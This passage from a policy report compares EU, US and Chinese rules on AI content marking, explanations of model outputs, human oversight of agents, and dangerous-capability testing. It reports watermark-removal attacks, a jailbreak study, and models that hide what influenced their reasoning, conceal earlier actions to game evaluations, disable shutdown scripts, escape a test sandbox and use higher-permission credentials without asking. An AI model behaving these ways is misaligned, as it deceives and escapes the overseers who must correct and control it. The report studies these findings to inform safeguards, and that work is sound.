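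The EU's marking code only partly addresses the problem. Its signatories promise not to remove existing marks from material that people put into their systems, and to forbid users from removing them. The code only encourages platforms that have signed to preserve metadata. China's approach is stronger here because platforms must look for the mark and act on it. But once the metadata is gone, China's approach relies on the platform's own detection, and the EU code's drafters judged detection without marks too immature to meet the EU's standard.

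Watermarks last longer, but a determined person can often remove them. *UnMarker* (2025), by Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, describes an attack that needs neither the secret key nor access to the detector. It changes an image's fine structure, where watermarks are usually embedded. After the attack, the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable in only 43% of images. That detection rate would catch some careless forgers, but a newspaper could not assume an image was free of AI-generated content because the detector found no watermark.

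Someone can also copy a watermark onto a real photograph to discredit it. The marking code therefore asks signatories to test their marks against both copying and removal. They must also test whether the marks survive ordinary treatment such as compression, cropping, translation, and printing and scanning.

Even an intact watermark is useful only to someone who has the right detector. According to IPTC, fact-checkers currently have to upload an image to one company's tool after another. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make this easier, for example with a shared detector or a public signpost in the file that shows which detector to use. An earlier draft would have required a publicly readable watermark in all images, audio and video, but the final code makes it one option among several. Companies may solve part of the problem themselves by sharing a watermarking technology. Google's watermark,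 SynthID, already has partners including OpenAI, NVIDIA and Apple, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

Open-weight models are the largest gap. A company that runs its own model can mark everything that leaves its servers. Someone who downloads a model can skip that step, and can remove a watermark built into the model by retraining it or editing its parameters, as Tse and colleagues explain. A business that offers the downloaded model to Europeans still has to mark its outputs, and a service offered to the public in China has to follow the labelling standard. A person producing fake news photographs at home is unlikely to mark them. Under the EU code, signatories need only tell users of open-source models, in the documentation, not to alter or remove the metadata.

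The laws that took effect in August 2026 may improve on the results from 2025, but outsiders will have trouble measuring by how much. The marking code calls for low error rates but doesn't set a number. Each signatory tests its marks against its own benchmarks until the field has recognised ones. Two companies could therefore both report that 95% of their marks survive, even if one tested them with light compression and the other with a serious attempt to remove them.

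## Explaining models and their outputs

Records and watermarks can show which model produced an answer, but not why. Officials use "explainability" and "transparency" for three kinds of information. A user may want the reason for a particular output. A regulator or a business customer may want to know how the developer built the model, what it does well and where it fails. Researchers may want to know which computations inside the model led to an output.

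Suppose a bank puts the developer's chat service on its website, and the service turns down a customer who asks about a loan. She needs to know the reason, which may be that her existing debts are too high. The model's parameter count would not help her. A regulator would need other information, because knowing why one customer was refused reveals little about how the service treats everyone else.

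In all three markets, a person affected by a model's decision has some right to a reason, mostly under credit and data protection laws that are older than the AI standards. American and Chinese guidance also encourages research into how models work internally, but sets no test for it. The harder problem is technical, because a language model can always produce a reason and that reason may be wrong.

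### What the American documents ask for

The AI RMF lists "explainable and interpretable" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from the framework, uses "transparency" for what happened in a system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so and what that means for the user. *Risks of gen AI*, from the law firm Mallesons, instead uses "interpretability" for the study of a model's inner mechanics and "explainability" for a higher-level account. A bank that orders an "interpretability report" from a supplier should therefore specify which meaning it intends.

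NIST suggests managing a lack of explainability by describing how the system works in terms that suit the reader's role and knowledge. It warns that making a system easier to interpret can reduce accuracy or privacy. The more technical Generative AI Profile suggests counterfactual prompts, in which a tester changes one detail of the input to see whether the output changes, and methods that estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output.

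NIST's most useful test of an explanation comes from an older report. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose that an explainable system should do four things:

- give evidence or a reason for its output
- give it in a form that the intended reader understands
- reflect correctly how the system produced the output
- operate only in conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough

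NIST's *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes "explanation accuracy", its third principle, from the accuracy of the decision. A bank could be right to refuse a loan that a customer cannot afford and still give her a false reason.

Phillips and colleagues do not expect every system to explain itself. In 2021 they knew of no system that could discuss its reasons in a two-way conversation. Chat services now do this easily, which makes the third principle more important, because a fluent answer can meet the first two without being true.

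Unlike these voluntary standards, American credit law requires lenders to explain their decisions. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty also covers an enquiry if the lender evaluates her information, decides to decline and tells her so, because the enquiry then counts as an application.

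### What the European documents ask for

The AI Act divides the work of explaining a high-risk system between its provider and its deployer. A system that assesses people's creditworthiness is normally high-risk. Its provider must design it so that the deployer, such as a bank, can interpret its output, and must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain, including the system's accuracy, its foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe any technical features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has none may have little to describe.

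Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, the customer can obtain from the bank "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* lists the original start date as 2 August 2026, but the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the rules for those systems to December 2027.

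The delay makes little difference for loans, because Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to an explanation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides one for significant decisions that are fully automated. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, discusses the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. An automated credit check had found a woman too unreliable for a phone contract, and the credit-check company cited trade secrets when she asked why. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles used to reach her result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The company might meet this duty by telling her how different data would have changed the result.

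If a bank employee makes the final decision after reading the model's recommendation, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 can cover the decision. For consumer loans, a new EU credit directive, due to apply from 20 November 2026, will also let people ask for a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment and a review by a person.

BEUC wants explanations detailed enough for consumers to recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight. The court's reasoning gives this some support because it links the right to an explanation to people's ability to challenge a decision. But Article 86 mentions only the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, so a bank could reasonably argue that it need not hand over its validation results. BEUC has asked for official guidelines on this point.

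The Code of Practice adds almost nothing for customers because its documentation form is not meant for them. The Safety and Security chapter mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning only as one example of an emerging safety measure. A developer could meet every commitment in the Code without explaining any outputs to users.

### What the Chinese documents ask for

TC260 treats poor explainability as a risk that comes from the technology itself. According to version 3.0 of its framework, opaque reasoning makes it hard to predict or attribute outputs, correct errors quickly, and work out who is responsible. TC260 is concerned more with control and accountability than with customer dissatisfaction.

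The first version of the framework, which SESEC reproduced in English, recommended explaining a system's internal structure, reasoning logic and outputs in a way that accurately reflects how it produces results. This is very close to the "explanation accuracy" that NIST's researchers had proposed three years earlier. As written, the recommendation covers more of a model's internal workings than the AI Act does. However, TC260 gave no method for checking such an explanation, although its security assessment sets detailed pass marks for content.

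China's binding rules come closer to giving customers the explanations they want. Its 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms cover personalised feeds, search rankings, content generation and automated decisions. Providers must tell users that a service uses an algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main workings. If the algorithm significantly affects a user's rights or interests, the provider must also give an explanation. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on them, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

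The Chinese right to an explanation resembles the European one, and American credit law is more exact than either about what a lender has to say. The rules on explanation therefore fit poorly with the idea that Europe protects individuals while China protects state control.

### Testing a model's stated reasoning

A simple program can print the rule it applied, but a language model writes an explanation the way it writes anything else, by producing likely text one token at a time. Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers have tested whether they are one.

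In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hidden bias. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Across 13 kinds of task, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and often gave a plausible argument for the wrong option.

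Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Claude's explanations that left out the hint were on average longer than those that mentioned it.

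METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, objected that these hints were too easy, because a model can follow a professor's remark without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), its researchers used clues so complex that a model had to work through them in writing, and the models' reasoning nearly always revealed the clue. Written reasoning may therefore be good evidence about a long task, which is why supervisors want to read it. A loan refusal is more like the easy case, because the model could decide in one step, influenced by a name or a postcode, and then write a plausible explanation based on income.

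These results come from models that are several generations old, and newer ones may do better or worse. A bank should run the same kind of test on the version it uses and repeat it after every update. *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) names updates that invalidate earlier explanations as one of the main causes of the problem in finance. More worryingly, TC260's latest framework cites reports of models that hid their earlier actions to get a better evaluation.

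### Looking inside the model

If a model's own account is unreliable, researchers can instead examine its computation directly, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. One method is to train a second, more readable model to imitate the first. This second model consists of "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable idea, such as a city or a rhyme. Researchers trace which features activate which others, then suppress or strengthen some of them in the original model to see whether its answer changes as predicted.

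*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model's answer was correct, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school, instead of the process it had used.

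The method gave the researchers a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In a companion paper on a smaller model, the best imitation of that model predicted the same next token as the original about half the time. An explanation based on such an imitation can therefore be wrong about the original.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the model itself simpler by training small models in which most connections were zero. They removed everything a model did not need for a given task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of similar ability, and people could follow some of them completely. But such models need a lot of computing power to train and run for what they can do.

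Models may also have some limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is scientifically remarkable but too unreliable for a bank to depend on.

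This research helps developers find faults, and a regulator might one day ask for it, but customers need something simpler. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) argues that researchers' explanation techniques are often too complex, uncertain or restricted for legal use. Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability* reports that Michael Hsu, a former acting head of the US regulator of national banks, wants banks and regulators to take a more decision-focused approach to language models. Loan officers' decisions are already assessed without examining their brains. Banks should also test a model in a way they can't test a loan officer, by giving it the same case a hundred times with one fact changed.

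### The refused loan

Suppose the customer earns €2,400 a month and already pays €700 on other debts. The new loan would add €200, bringing her repayments to 37.5% of her income, above the bank's limit of 35%.

In the safer design, an ordinary program applies the limit and the language model only puts the result into words. The bank could then tell the applicant that an automated check refused the loan because her repayments would exceed 35% of her income, and it can prove this from the log. It could also tell her that a loan costing €140 a month or less would pass. It should add which figures it used and how she can ask for a person to review them.

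In the riskier design, the language model reads her details and decides by itself. It might give her the same explanation, but the bank would not know whether it was true. To find out, the bank could lower her debts in the input and run the enquiry 100 times. If the model still refused 90 times, debt was probably not the main reason. If the bank changed only her postcode and refusals fell to 20, it would have found a more likely cause and possibly a case of illegal discrimination.

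| Document | What would satisfy it | What would only look like an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's four principles | The debt limit, in plain words, with evidence that it caused the refusal | The same words from a model that decided on other grounds |
| US credit law | "Your debts are too high for your income" | "You did not reach our minimum score" |
| GDPR | The data used and how they led to this result | The full scoring formula |
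| AI Act, Article 86 | What the AI system did and the main elements of the decision | "AI helps us make fair decisions" |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Instructions that let the bank interpret the system's output | A brochure that gives only an average accuracy |
| Code of Practice | A completed model form for authorities; nothing for the customer | The same form, sent to the customer |
| TC260's framework | An account that reflects how the system reached the refusal | A plausible account that nobody has tested |
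| Chinese data and algorithm law | An explanation of her own result, as well as the published summary of the algorithm | The published summary alone |

The answer from the safer design would largely suffice in all three markets, with changes to the language and the office that handles complaints. The bank gives up little by using this design, because comparing repayments with a limit does not require a language model. Some researchers hold that models simple enough to read are less accurate, but Phillips and colleagues also cite Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who disputes this. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use a readable model unless someone can show that none is as accurate.

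A bank could easily miss one more possibility, that the chat service refused only because its instructions forbid it to discuss loans. In that case nobody has assessed the customer's credit, and the right answer is that the service cannot handle loan enquiries and she should contact a branch. Telling her instead that her debts were too high would report a credit decision the bank never made, and she might not apply again.

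## Keeping people in control of AI systems

A bank customer who disagrees with an automated refusal can ask for a person to review it. The review helps her only if that person sees the facts, has time to consider them and has the authority to overrule the model. AI agents make oversight harder, because an agent that can send payments may do so before anyone checks.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed duties on human oversight, but they cover only high-risk systems. American guidance lets each organisation decide what people should do to oversee AI. China's guidance covers agents in the most detail and gives the user the final decision. In experiments, people often accept a machine's mistakes, so a rule that merely requires a person in the process guarantees little.

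### Three forms of oversight

The airline could keep people in control of its refund agent in three ways. An employee could approve each refund before the agent sends it, which engineers call having a human "in the loop". An employee could instead watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong (a human "on the loop"). Or managers could decide in advance which payments the agent may make, and cut off its access if it misbehaves.

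Approving every action takes a lot of staff time. If the airline receives 2,000 refund requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, the checks take 100 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than 12 people. Watching the system takes less work, but it is effective only if the employee notices a mistake in time and can undo it, and money sent to a stranger's account is hard to get back. Limits on what the system can do work at any speed, but only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Most real systems need a mixture of approval, watching and limits.

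### What the European texts require

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. The amount of oversight depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context.

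The provider can leave some of these measures to the deployer. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a watch list. At least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

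The draft standard for Article 14 is prEN 18229-1, which also covers logs and transparency. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines the drafts as they stood in January 2026, when most were still confidential. A related draft on cybersecurity gives the example of an email assistant that needs access to read messages but should not be able to send or delete them. The airline could apply the same idea by letting its agent read every booking but pay only certain refunds.

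According to Nannini and colleagues, Article 14 would cover the refund agent only if it were used in decisions such as those on credit or insurance. They also conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. In early 2026 the AI Office had not yet published guidance specifically on agents.

The Code of Practice applies to the model, regardless of what anyone builds with it, so it gives the airline no guidance on who should approve a refund. It requires signatories to assess the systemic risk of loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

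### What the American texts ask for

The AI RMF recommends that organisations define people's roles in using and overseeing AI, and document how the oversight works. It allows arrangements ranging from fully manual to fully autonomous. The Generative AI Profile adds automation bias and over-reliance to the problems an organisation should manage.

An airline could let its agent pay every refund unsupervised and still follow the framework, provided it had assessed the risk, put someone in charge and kept a way to switch the agent off. This flexibility suits a tool that drafts emails, but it gives an outside reviewer little basis for calling the airline's choice wrong.

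### What the Chinese texts ask for

Human control is one of the five principles in version 3.0 of TC260's framework, under the official English heading "Ensuring trustworthy application and preventing loss of control". The Chinese text ends with the aim of 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensuring that AI always remains under human control". To achieve this, it calls for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. It also lists out-of-control agents as a prominent risk.

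Sheehan and Singer report that Version 2.0's principles for trustworthy AI had already called for human control at critical stages so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Version 2.0 also suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

In May 2026, the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry then issued separate guidelines on AI agents, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The guidelines distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent makes autonomously, as Hogan Lovells' *The Month in 5 Bytes* (2026) explains. An agent must not exceed its authorisation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. AsiaOne's *How China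 is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the user keeps the final say even over autonomous decisions.

The guidelines, in the bilingual text published by Sinocism, call for tools that detect, intervene in, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. Recovery is useful because stopping an agent does not reverse the payments it has already sent. The guidelines also support mandatory standards in healthcare, transport, media and public security, so parts of them may become binding.

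China has moved faster on agents that come preinstalled on phones, tablets and wearables. *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (周, 2026) describes a notice of 6 November in which the industry ministry added such agents to its controls on telecoms devices. Under the notice, a manufacturer needs an expert assessment before it offers users an updated agent. *手机里预装的智能体要“持证上岗”了* (People's Daily Online, 2026) adds that each agent should carry a unique identity code. An agent also may not force access to an app whose developer has not declared consent.

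### Whose control each text means

"Human control" can mean control by different people. Article 14 gives control to the deployer's staff, although its purpose is to protect the people the system affects. The GDPR separately gives those people the right to have a person intervene in a significant, fully automated decision. The AI RMF puts the organisation in charge. Under the Code, the provider must keep control of its model on behalf of everyone else.

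The Chinese guidelines give control to the user, which makes sense for a personal assistant but works less well for the airline's refund agent. If the passenger counts as the user, she can hardly have the final say over whether the airline pays her. If the airline is the user, the guidelines protect its authority and give her no protection.

The Chinese texts also give the state a role. CNR reports that version 3.0 gives companies the main responsibility for building safety into their products, while the government writes rules and monitors risks. Sheehan and Singer observe that for the Communist Party, an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control. But a company needs much the same way to stop an AI system whether it is worried about a regulator or about the system making a payment it shouldn't.

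AI agents also involve the owners of the other apps they use. 冀文超 (2026), in *AI智能体的数据授权谁说了算*, argues that a user's authorisation should be enough for an agent to act in that user's accounts. If a traveller may lawfully press the search button in an airline's app, it would be odd for the law to forbid her agent from pressing it for her. The article cites an American appeal ruling of August 2026 in Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose browser agent shops on Amazon for its users. The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon, and it lifted a preliminary injunction.

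China's November notice, by contrast, requires the app's developer to agree as well when the agent is preinstalled. A passenger's phone agent might therefore be allowed to use an airline's app without the airline's consent in the United States but not in China.

### Whether people catch a machine's mistakes

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment in which 80 students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. Students without the aid noticed 97% of the events they had to respond to. Those with the aid noticed only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

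Experts are less easily misled by wrong AI suggestions, but they are still misled too often. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced classified 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. The bank's loan reviewer may be at least as susceptible as the radiologists and probably has less training.

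Adding a person can make the result worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by a modest quarter of a standard deviation or so. Working together tended to improve results where people were already better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. The finding concerns average accuracy, so a human reviewer could still prevent a few rare disasters.

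Reviewers outside the laboratory sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them of the fault. Unlike a reviewer who sees only the model's summary, they had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could judge the case without the score.

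Software design can also help people avoid following an AI's mistakes. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), a study of 199 people, found that participants copied wrong suggestions less often when the software made them think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's answer. Participants liked these versions least, so a company that chooses its review screen by employee satisfaction may end up with one that leads reviewers to accept more wrong suggestions.

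Ben Green drew a stronger conclusion from such research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argued that people generally can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that requiring it gives flawed systems a false legitimacy. He wanted agencies to show that oversight works before relying on it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly meets this demand, because it requires oversight to be effective and names automation bias. But overseers who know about the bias can still have it, and the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

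### Supervising agents that act quickly

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish one task, and people tire of approving them. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it means a dangerous request arrives after a long run of safe ones, when people are least likely to read it.

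As users gain experience with an AI agent, they shift from approving each step to watching it work. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This shift may be sensible for a programmer who can restore yesterday's files, but it is a poor model for payments, which can be hard to reverse.

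Another option is to have a second model check the first. Anthropic's automatic mode does this, and blocks actions that look dangerous or go beyond what the user asked for. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, the checker missed 17%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. A checker like this can read every step without the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but a company whose agents send large sums should not treat it as the final safeguard.

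The stop button can also fail. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models simple tasks and warned them that the computer would soon shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script to finish their tasks. One did so in up to 97% of trials, despite being explicitly told not to interfere. The setting was artificial, and the models had access to the script. Newer models may behave differently, but engineers can avoid the problem by putting the shutdown control where the model cannot edit it.

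AI systems can get around the limits set for them. AsiaOne reports that in August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. People's Daily Online reports that a Chinese research institute warned in November of agents that find credentials with higher permissions and continue without asking the user. Since this leaves no record of approval, an auditor who reads only the approvals would find nothing wrong. Nannini and colleagues therefore recommend restricting an agent's permissions outside the model that generates its actions.

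### Approval points for a refund agent

Suppose the airline lets the agent version of its chat service send refunds. It could divide the decisions like this:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Looking up a booking and the refund policy | The agent |
| Refund of up to €250 to the card that paid | The agent, if an ordinary program confirms that the fare rules allow it |
| Larger refund, or an exception to the rules | An employee, who reads the booking before seeing the agent's recommendation |
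| Payment to another card or account | An employee, after checking who is asking |
| Refusal | The agent, but the passenger can have an employee review it |
| Restart after payments reach €15,000 in an hour | A manager; until then the payment system sends nothing |
| Change to any of these limits | Managers; the agent has no access |

If 100 of the 2,000 daily requests need an employee, the work falls from 100 hours to five. The hourly cap limits losses from mistakes that happen too fast for people to catch. At an average of €100 a refund, normal traffic would cost at most about €8,000 an hour. If a faulty update made both the agent and the program accept false claims, and criminals collected one €250 refund every second, they would take €900,000 in an hour without a cap. The cap would stop payments after one minute, limiting the loss to 60 refunds, or €15,000.

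The cap won't catch mistakes that build up slowly, so employees should also check a random sample of the automatic refunds. If 1% are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one error, while a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. Checking 300 over five days, at 60 a day, would take three hours a day. The airline should also slip a few known errors into the employees' approval queue. If employees approve most of these, the approval step offers little protection, even if it looks good in the records.

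Article 14 would not normally apply to this agent, but the design would meet much of what it requires. The weak point would be an employee with a target of one approval every ten seconds, who would not have time to use their authority to refuse. The GDPR right to human intervention might not cover the refusal of a €60 refund, because that is hardly a significant decision, but it could cover the refusal of a much larger refund. Offering human review to everyone is therefore simpler than deciding case by case.

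The airline's table would satisfy the AI RMF, as would a much looser one, if the airline recorded who was responsible and why it chose those limits. The table would not replace the assessment of loss of control that the Code requires from the developer of the underlying model.

For China, the table already separates what the agent may do alone from what needs a person, much as the May guidelines recommend. The airline should add how it would recover wrongly sent money, because recovery is part of control under the guidelines. It should also name the people who can stop the agent at night, when the office is closed but the agent is still paying refunds.

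The approval points would change if the agent belonged to the passenger and spent her money, for example on a new ticket. EU payment law would then usually require her to confirm the payment with two forms of identification tied to the amount and the recipient. In China, an agent that came with her phone would also need the airline's consent to use its app. In the United States, the airline might try to use its terms of service to keep the agent out, but the Amazon ruling would give her an argument against that.

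## Testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting incidents

The airline can limit what its refund agent pays out, but its approval rules can't stop a stranger from using the same model to break into a hospital's computers. The model's developer has to look for that danger before release. The developer identifies the risks, sets thresholds, tests the model, reduces the risks, decides whether to release the model and reports incidents afterwards.

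The EU's Code of Practice covers all of these steps. California's law, and soon New York's, requires large developers to follow a procedure they write themselves. American federal testing is voluntary, and so are the Chinese documents that cover weapons and hacking in detail. No authority in the three markets has published the test score at which a model becomes too good at hacking to release.

### Identifying the risks

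The Code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks that their model might create. The cyber offence category includes models that make sophisticated attacks much easier for people who could not have carried them out before.

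California's list is shorter and does not name manipulation separately. Its law concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon, evaded control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A model that coaches a human hacker through an attack clearly falls under the Code, but arguably not under California's definition, because a person was in charge.

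A developer can still cover both the California law and the Code with one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its published framework under the California law and also addresses the Code, including the Code's four risks.

In China, the red lines in version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework cover nearly the same four areas as the Code, according to Tse and colleagues. The latest TC260 guidance also has a separate section on hacking, which warns that people can now launch complex attacks by typing instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent might attack a system on its own initiative while doing a legitimate task.

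*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends threat modelling to turn a listed risk into specific tests. The developer works out who might misuse the model and how. For example, criminals who want to hold a hospital to ransom must get into its network, gain administrator rights, spread to other machines and encrypt the files. If they usually get stuck on gaining administrator rights, the developer learns most by testing whether the model can do that step.

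### Setting thresholds

Most developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability is only a proxy for risk, which established standards express as the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a model that is expert at hacking but available only to fifty vetted defenders may be less dangerous than a mediocre one that anyone can download.

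Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline, but they choose different baselines. Suppose novices complete 30 of 100 attack tasks with a new model, 27 with the best existing model and 5 with only a search engine. The new model adds 3 tasks compared with the existing model, or 25 compared with the search engine. If every developer compares its new model with the best existing one, small increases can add up to a large one that no developer ever had to justify.

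The Code lets each signatory set its own numerical thresholds but restricts how it chooses them. Under the measure quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the thresholds must be clear and measurable, and the signatory must justify them. The signatory must also define risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its models have not reached, and estimate when they will reach it. Zhang and colleagues note that this gives the authorities time to prepare. California also requires large developers to describe their thresholds, but gives much less guidance on what makes a good one.

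Assessors judge whether a model has crossed one of the Chinese framework's yellow or red lines by looking at what it can do, who might misuse it and where people will use it. No formula converts the result into one of TC260's five risk levels, which grade applications. An application could therefore get a high TC260 grade because of what the model is used to run, even if the model is below every yellow line.

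The American federal threshold may be the most precise of all, but the National Security Agency (NSA) sets it through a classified process.

### Testing the model

Developers use three main kinds of test. The cheapest is a set of questions that tests what a model knows about a subject such as software flaws. In an agentic test, the model gets tools and tries to break into a simulated network. An uplift study measures how much further people get on a task with the model than another group gets without it. Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much a model would help someone cause harm, but they take weeks and need volunteers.

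A high score on a test for a dangerous capability shows that the model can do the task, but a low score is weaker evidence that it can't. The testers may have used poor tools or given up too early, or the model may have behaved differently because it was being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

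The Code addresses part of this problem. Signatories must use the best available methods to draw out a model's abilities, and must normally have qualified outside evaluators test it too. They can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluators. Between full evaluations, signatories run lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as after a large increase in training computation or in the number of users. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template that the evaluation nonprofit METR based on the Code, adds safety margins that depend on how uncertain the test results are.

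CAISI's published evaluations compare models but do not set a pass mark. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. These figures show a weakness in DeepSeek's safeguards, but another developer cannot work out from them what percentage CAISI would consider acceptable.

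Chinese institutes also test models for hacking. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2025 study by a government-affiliated institute that examined 15 code-writing models and rated two as high risk. The institute was concerned, among other things, about how often amateurs could obtain complete attack code. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that most of the coding models in such state-affiliated tests lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse. Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models in seven areas, including hacking, deception and self-replication. In the July 2025 edition of their report, Liu and colleagues found that no model had crossed the yellow line for hacking. That finding is too old to be evidence about models released today.

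### Reducing the risk and deciding on release

If a model reaches a threshold, the developer can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts for suspicious use, reserve some functions for vetted customers and protect the model's parameters from theft. The developer then has to decide whether these safeguards are enough.

Under the measure quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), signatories to the Code use the thresholds to judge whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to develop, release or use it. If the risks are not acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold it. The signatory normally sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning by the time it releases the model, though in some cases it may send the full version up to 15 working days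 later. The AI Office does not approve the model before release.

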